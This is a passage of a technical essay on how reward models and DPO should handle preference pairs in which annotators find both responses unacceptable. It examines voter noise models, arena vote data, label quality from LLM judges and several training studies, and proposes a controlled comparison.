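The derivation assumes that people who reject a pair have the same preferences, on average, as those who don't. That can easily fail for factual questions. Suppose 20 of 40 annotators know the time in Singapore and reject both answers. If they had to choose, 16 of them would pick 10pm because it is closer to the correct time. The other 20 don't know the time, and 12 of them prefer 8pm because it is better written. If all 40 had to choose, 10pm would win by 24 votes to 16. Discarding the rejections leaves only the votes of annotators who don't know the time, which favor 8pm by 12 to 8, so the reward model learns the wrong order.

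Discarding these pairs can bias the fit even if all annotators are identical, depending on how their judgments vary. Chen and colleagues describe a voter who perceives the quality of each answer, rejects both if neither reaches a threshold, and otherwise picks the better one. They point out that raising the threshold leaves the stronger model's share of the remaining votes unchanged only if it would have won the same share of the comparisons that drop out. This condition holds exactly with the Gumbel noise that Rho and Lee assume, because the quality of the better answer is independent of which answer it was. It fails with normally distributed noise. If one response would win 75% of forced choices and the threshold is high enough that people reject both responses in 90% of pairs, that response wins about 90% of the remaining votes. The fitted model then ranks the two responses correctly but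 makes the gap between them nearly twice as large as it should be.

In the arena votes from January to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on unchanged pairs of models rose by about 14 points, while the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend (the 95% interval for its change was −1.9 to 1.9 points). These data can't distinguish the two kinds of noise, because under normal noise a rise in rejections from 10% to 24% would change the stronger model's share by only about one point. They do suggest that discarding rejected pairs is fairly harmless at ordinary rejection rates. The distortion would be worst on prompts where people reject nearly everything, and it would barely affect an average over all prompts.

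Discarding these pairs removes those same prompts. In Iyengar's analysis, Llama-3-8B-Instruct almost never solved 44 of the 128 mathematics problems. If both answers in each pair come from that model and annotators mark wrong answers as unacceptable, discarding will leave the reward model with almost no training data on those 44 problems, though it will still have to score answers to similar problems later.

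### Whether the labels on bad pairs are any good

The best reason to discard a pair of unacceptable responses is that its label may be noise. The few measurements available suggest that how noisy the labels are depends on who does the labelling. Meta's Llama 2 reward model matched human labels slightly more often on pairs of unsafe responses than on pairs of safe ones, so those labels were not unusually noisy. HelpSteer's "Neither" pairs may have noisier labels, because NVIDIA's annotators chose that option when a comparison seemed pointless.

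Labels from language models need more care. Yao and colleagues, who trained on wrong answers alone, asked models to compare two wrong answers directly. Llama 3 8B picked the less wrong one 49.6% of the time and GPT-3.5 49.4%, which is about chance. Accuracy rose to about 53% for both when Yao and colleagues kept only the judgments that stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped. It reached 59.0% when GPT-3.5 graded each answer and they kept only the 10% of pairs whose grades differed most. A developer can therefore keep only the bad pairs in which one response is clearly worse. For example, they might discard the pair "8pm" and "10pm" but would keep a useless recipe paired with a poisonous one.

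### What happened when researchers trained on low-quality pairs

The strongest evidence against low-quality pairs comes from *AIR*, where high-scoring pairs had a 9.35-point advantage. On ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult requests, the advantage was 17.1 points, and it appeared again when a different language model did the scoring.

However, the low-scoring pairs, whose winners scored at most 6 out of 9, weren't necessarily unacceptable. Most of the 17 models that wrote the responses averaged between 6 and 7, and a rubric that *AIR* used for another scoring prompt describes 6 to 7 as a strong response. The groups may also differ in their prompts, since prompts on which every model scores badly can only supply low-scoring pairs. The gain over ordinary data was much smaller than 9.35. Adding a preference for high scores to a dataset that already had moderate score differences raised the average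 from 42.60 to 43.96.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, removed the difference in quality within each pair. They chose 2,000 pairs in which both responses had the same high score and 2,000 in which both had the same low score, and trained two base models on each set with DPO. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares responses with those of a reference model:

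| Base model | Before DPO | After high-quality pairs | After low-quality pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.19% | 6.34% | 7.58% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.24% | 2.42% | 1.93% |

Pang and colleagues conclude that absolute quality helps slightly, but only the Mistral results support this. The differences between the two kinds of pair are 1.24 and 0.49 points, and standard errors for their other runs on this benchmark are mostly between 0.4 and 1.8 points, so both differences could be noise. The choice of winner was also close to arbitrary because the paired responses had equal scores. The experiment is therefore better evidence about forcing a winner onto tied pairs than about learning which of two bad responses is worse.

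In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) varied both responses in each pair. They sampled 200 responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and picked seven: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, the one nearest the mean score μ, and the ones nearest to one and two standard deviations σ above and below μ. They then trained each of four language models with DPO on each of the 21 possible pairings, for a total of 84 runs.

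Results improved as the preferred response got better, provided the rejected one was well chosen. The best pairing was usually μ + 2σ against μ − 2σ, which gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a length-corrected win rate of 48.2%. Pairing μ + 2σ with μ + σ gave only 34.6%, so using two of the model's best responses didn't make up for the small difference between them. Raising the preferred response while holding the rejected one fixed also widens the difference, so the improvement could come from the better response, the wider difference, or both.

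DPO did not make a model worse with any of the 21 pairings, even when both responses were far below the prompt's average. This is mild evidence that preferring the better of two poor responses does no harm. But these levels are relative to each prompt, so even the worst of 200 explanations of photosynthesis may be acceptable, while all 200 answers about Singapore may be wrong.

### Why a poor winner may matter more in DPO

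All three studies used DPO, which treats β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the score of response y, where π is the probability that the language model gives the response during training and π_ref is the probability it gave before. The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss on these scores. Each training step follows

β(1 − σ(gap)) × (∇log π(preferred) − ∇log π(rejected)),

and the first term inside the last bracket is the same one that appears when a model learns to imitate a response. If the preferred response is "10pm", DPO pushes the language model towards writing "10pm".

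A reward model trained on the same pair only gives "10pm" a higher score than the other answer. The language model then generates its own responses, and if one of them is right and scores higher than "10pm", reinforcement learning will favour that one. An overrated wrong answer does harm when it outscores the better answers the language model produces. If the language model produces no better answers, reinforcement learning will push it towards "10pm" too.

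However, DPO can lower the probabilities of both responses, including the preferred one, a known problem called likelihood displacement that Pang and colleagues discuss. Suppose a model answers "10pm" 30% of the time and "8pm" 20% of the time, and training triples the odds of the first against the second. The probabilities could end at 45% and 10%, or at 9% and 2%. The loss is the same in both cases, but all other answers together fall from 50% to 45% in the first and rise to 89% in the second. The second case would fit the gains in accuracy that Yao and colleagues found.

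In *AIR*, DPO's results also depended heavily on where the responses came from. The average over three benchmarks was 15.9 when every preferred response was a high-scoring one from another model and every rejected response was a low-scoring one from the model in training. It was 29.4 when the preferred and rejected responses each included both sources. A reward model doesn't generate text, so training it on pairs split by source can't suppress its own writing, but it could still learn to recognise the other models' style.

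Pang and colleagues' remedy for pairs with small differences would be a poor choice for pairs of two unacceptable responses. They first train on the clear pairs with DPO, then train the model to imitate the preferred response in the close ones. This raised the length-corrected win rate of Llama 3 8B from 9.4% to 14.4%. But imitating the preferred response in a bad pair teaches the model to give a wrong answer, so a developer would first have to check that the preferred response is acceptable.

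### A direct test on reward models

To compare the options for reward models, a researcher needs annotators to say which response in every pair is better and whether either is acceptable. The researcher could then use the same answers to build four training sets: one that keeps every forced choice, one that discards pairs with no acceptable response, one that records those pairs as ties, and one that adds an outside option. A fifth set should drop as many pairs at random as the second set discards, to control for dataset size. Copies of one network trained on the five sets would then differ only in how they handled pairs with no acceptable response.

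According to the algebra, recording these pairs as ties should weaken the ranking of two bad responses. Discarding them should too, though less if the network can learn about those flaws from other pairs. Only the outside option should reliably reduce the number of bad responses that pass a fixed cutoff on new prompts. The effect on the gap between a good response and the best bad one is the hardest to predict, because it depends on how much a network with shared weights learns from the rejections. The forced choices of annotators who found neither response acceptable would also show directly whether they were guessing.
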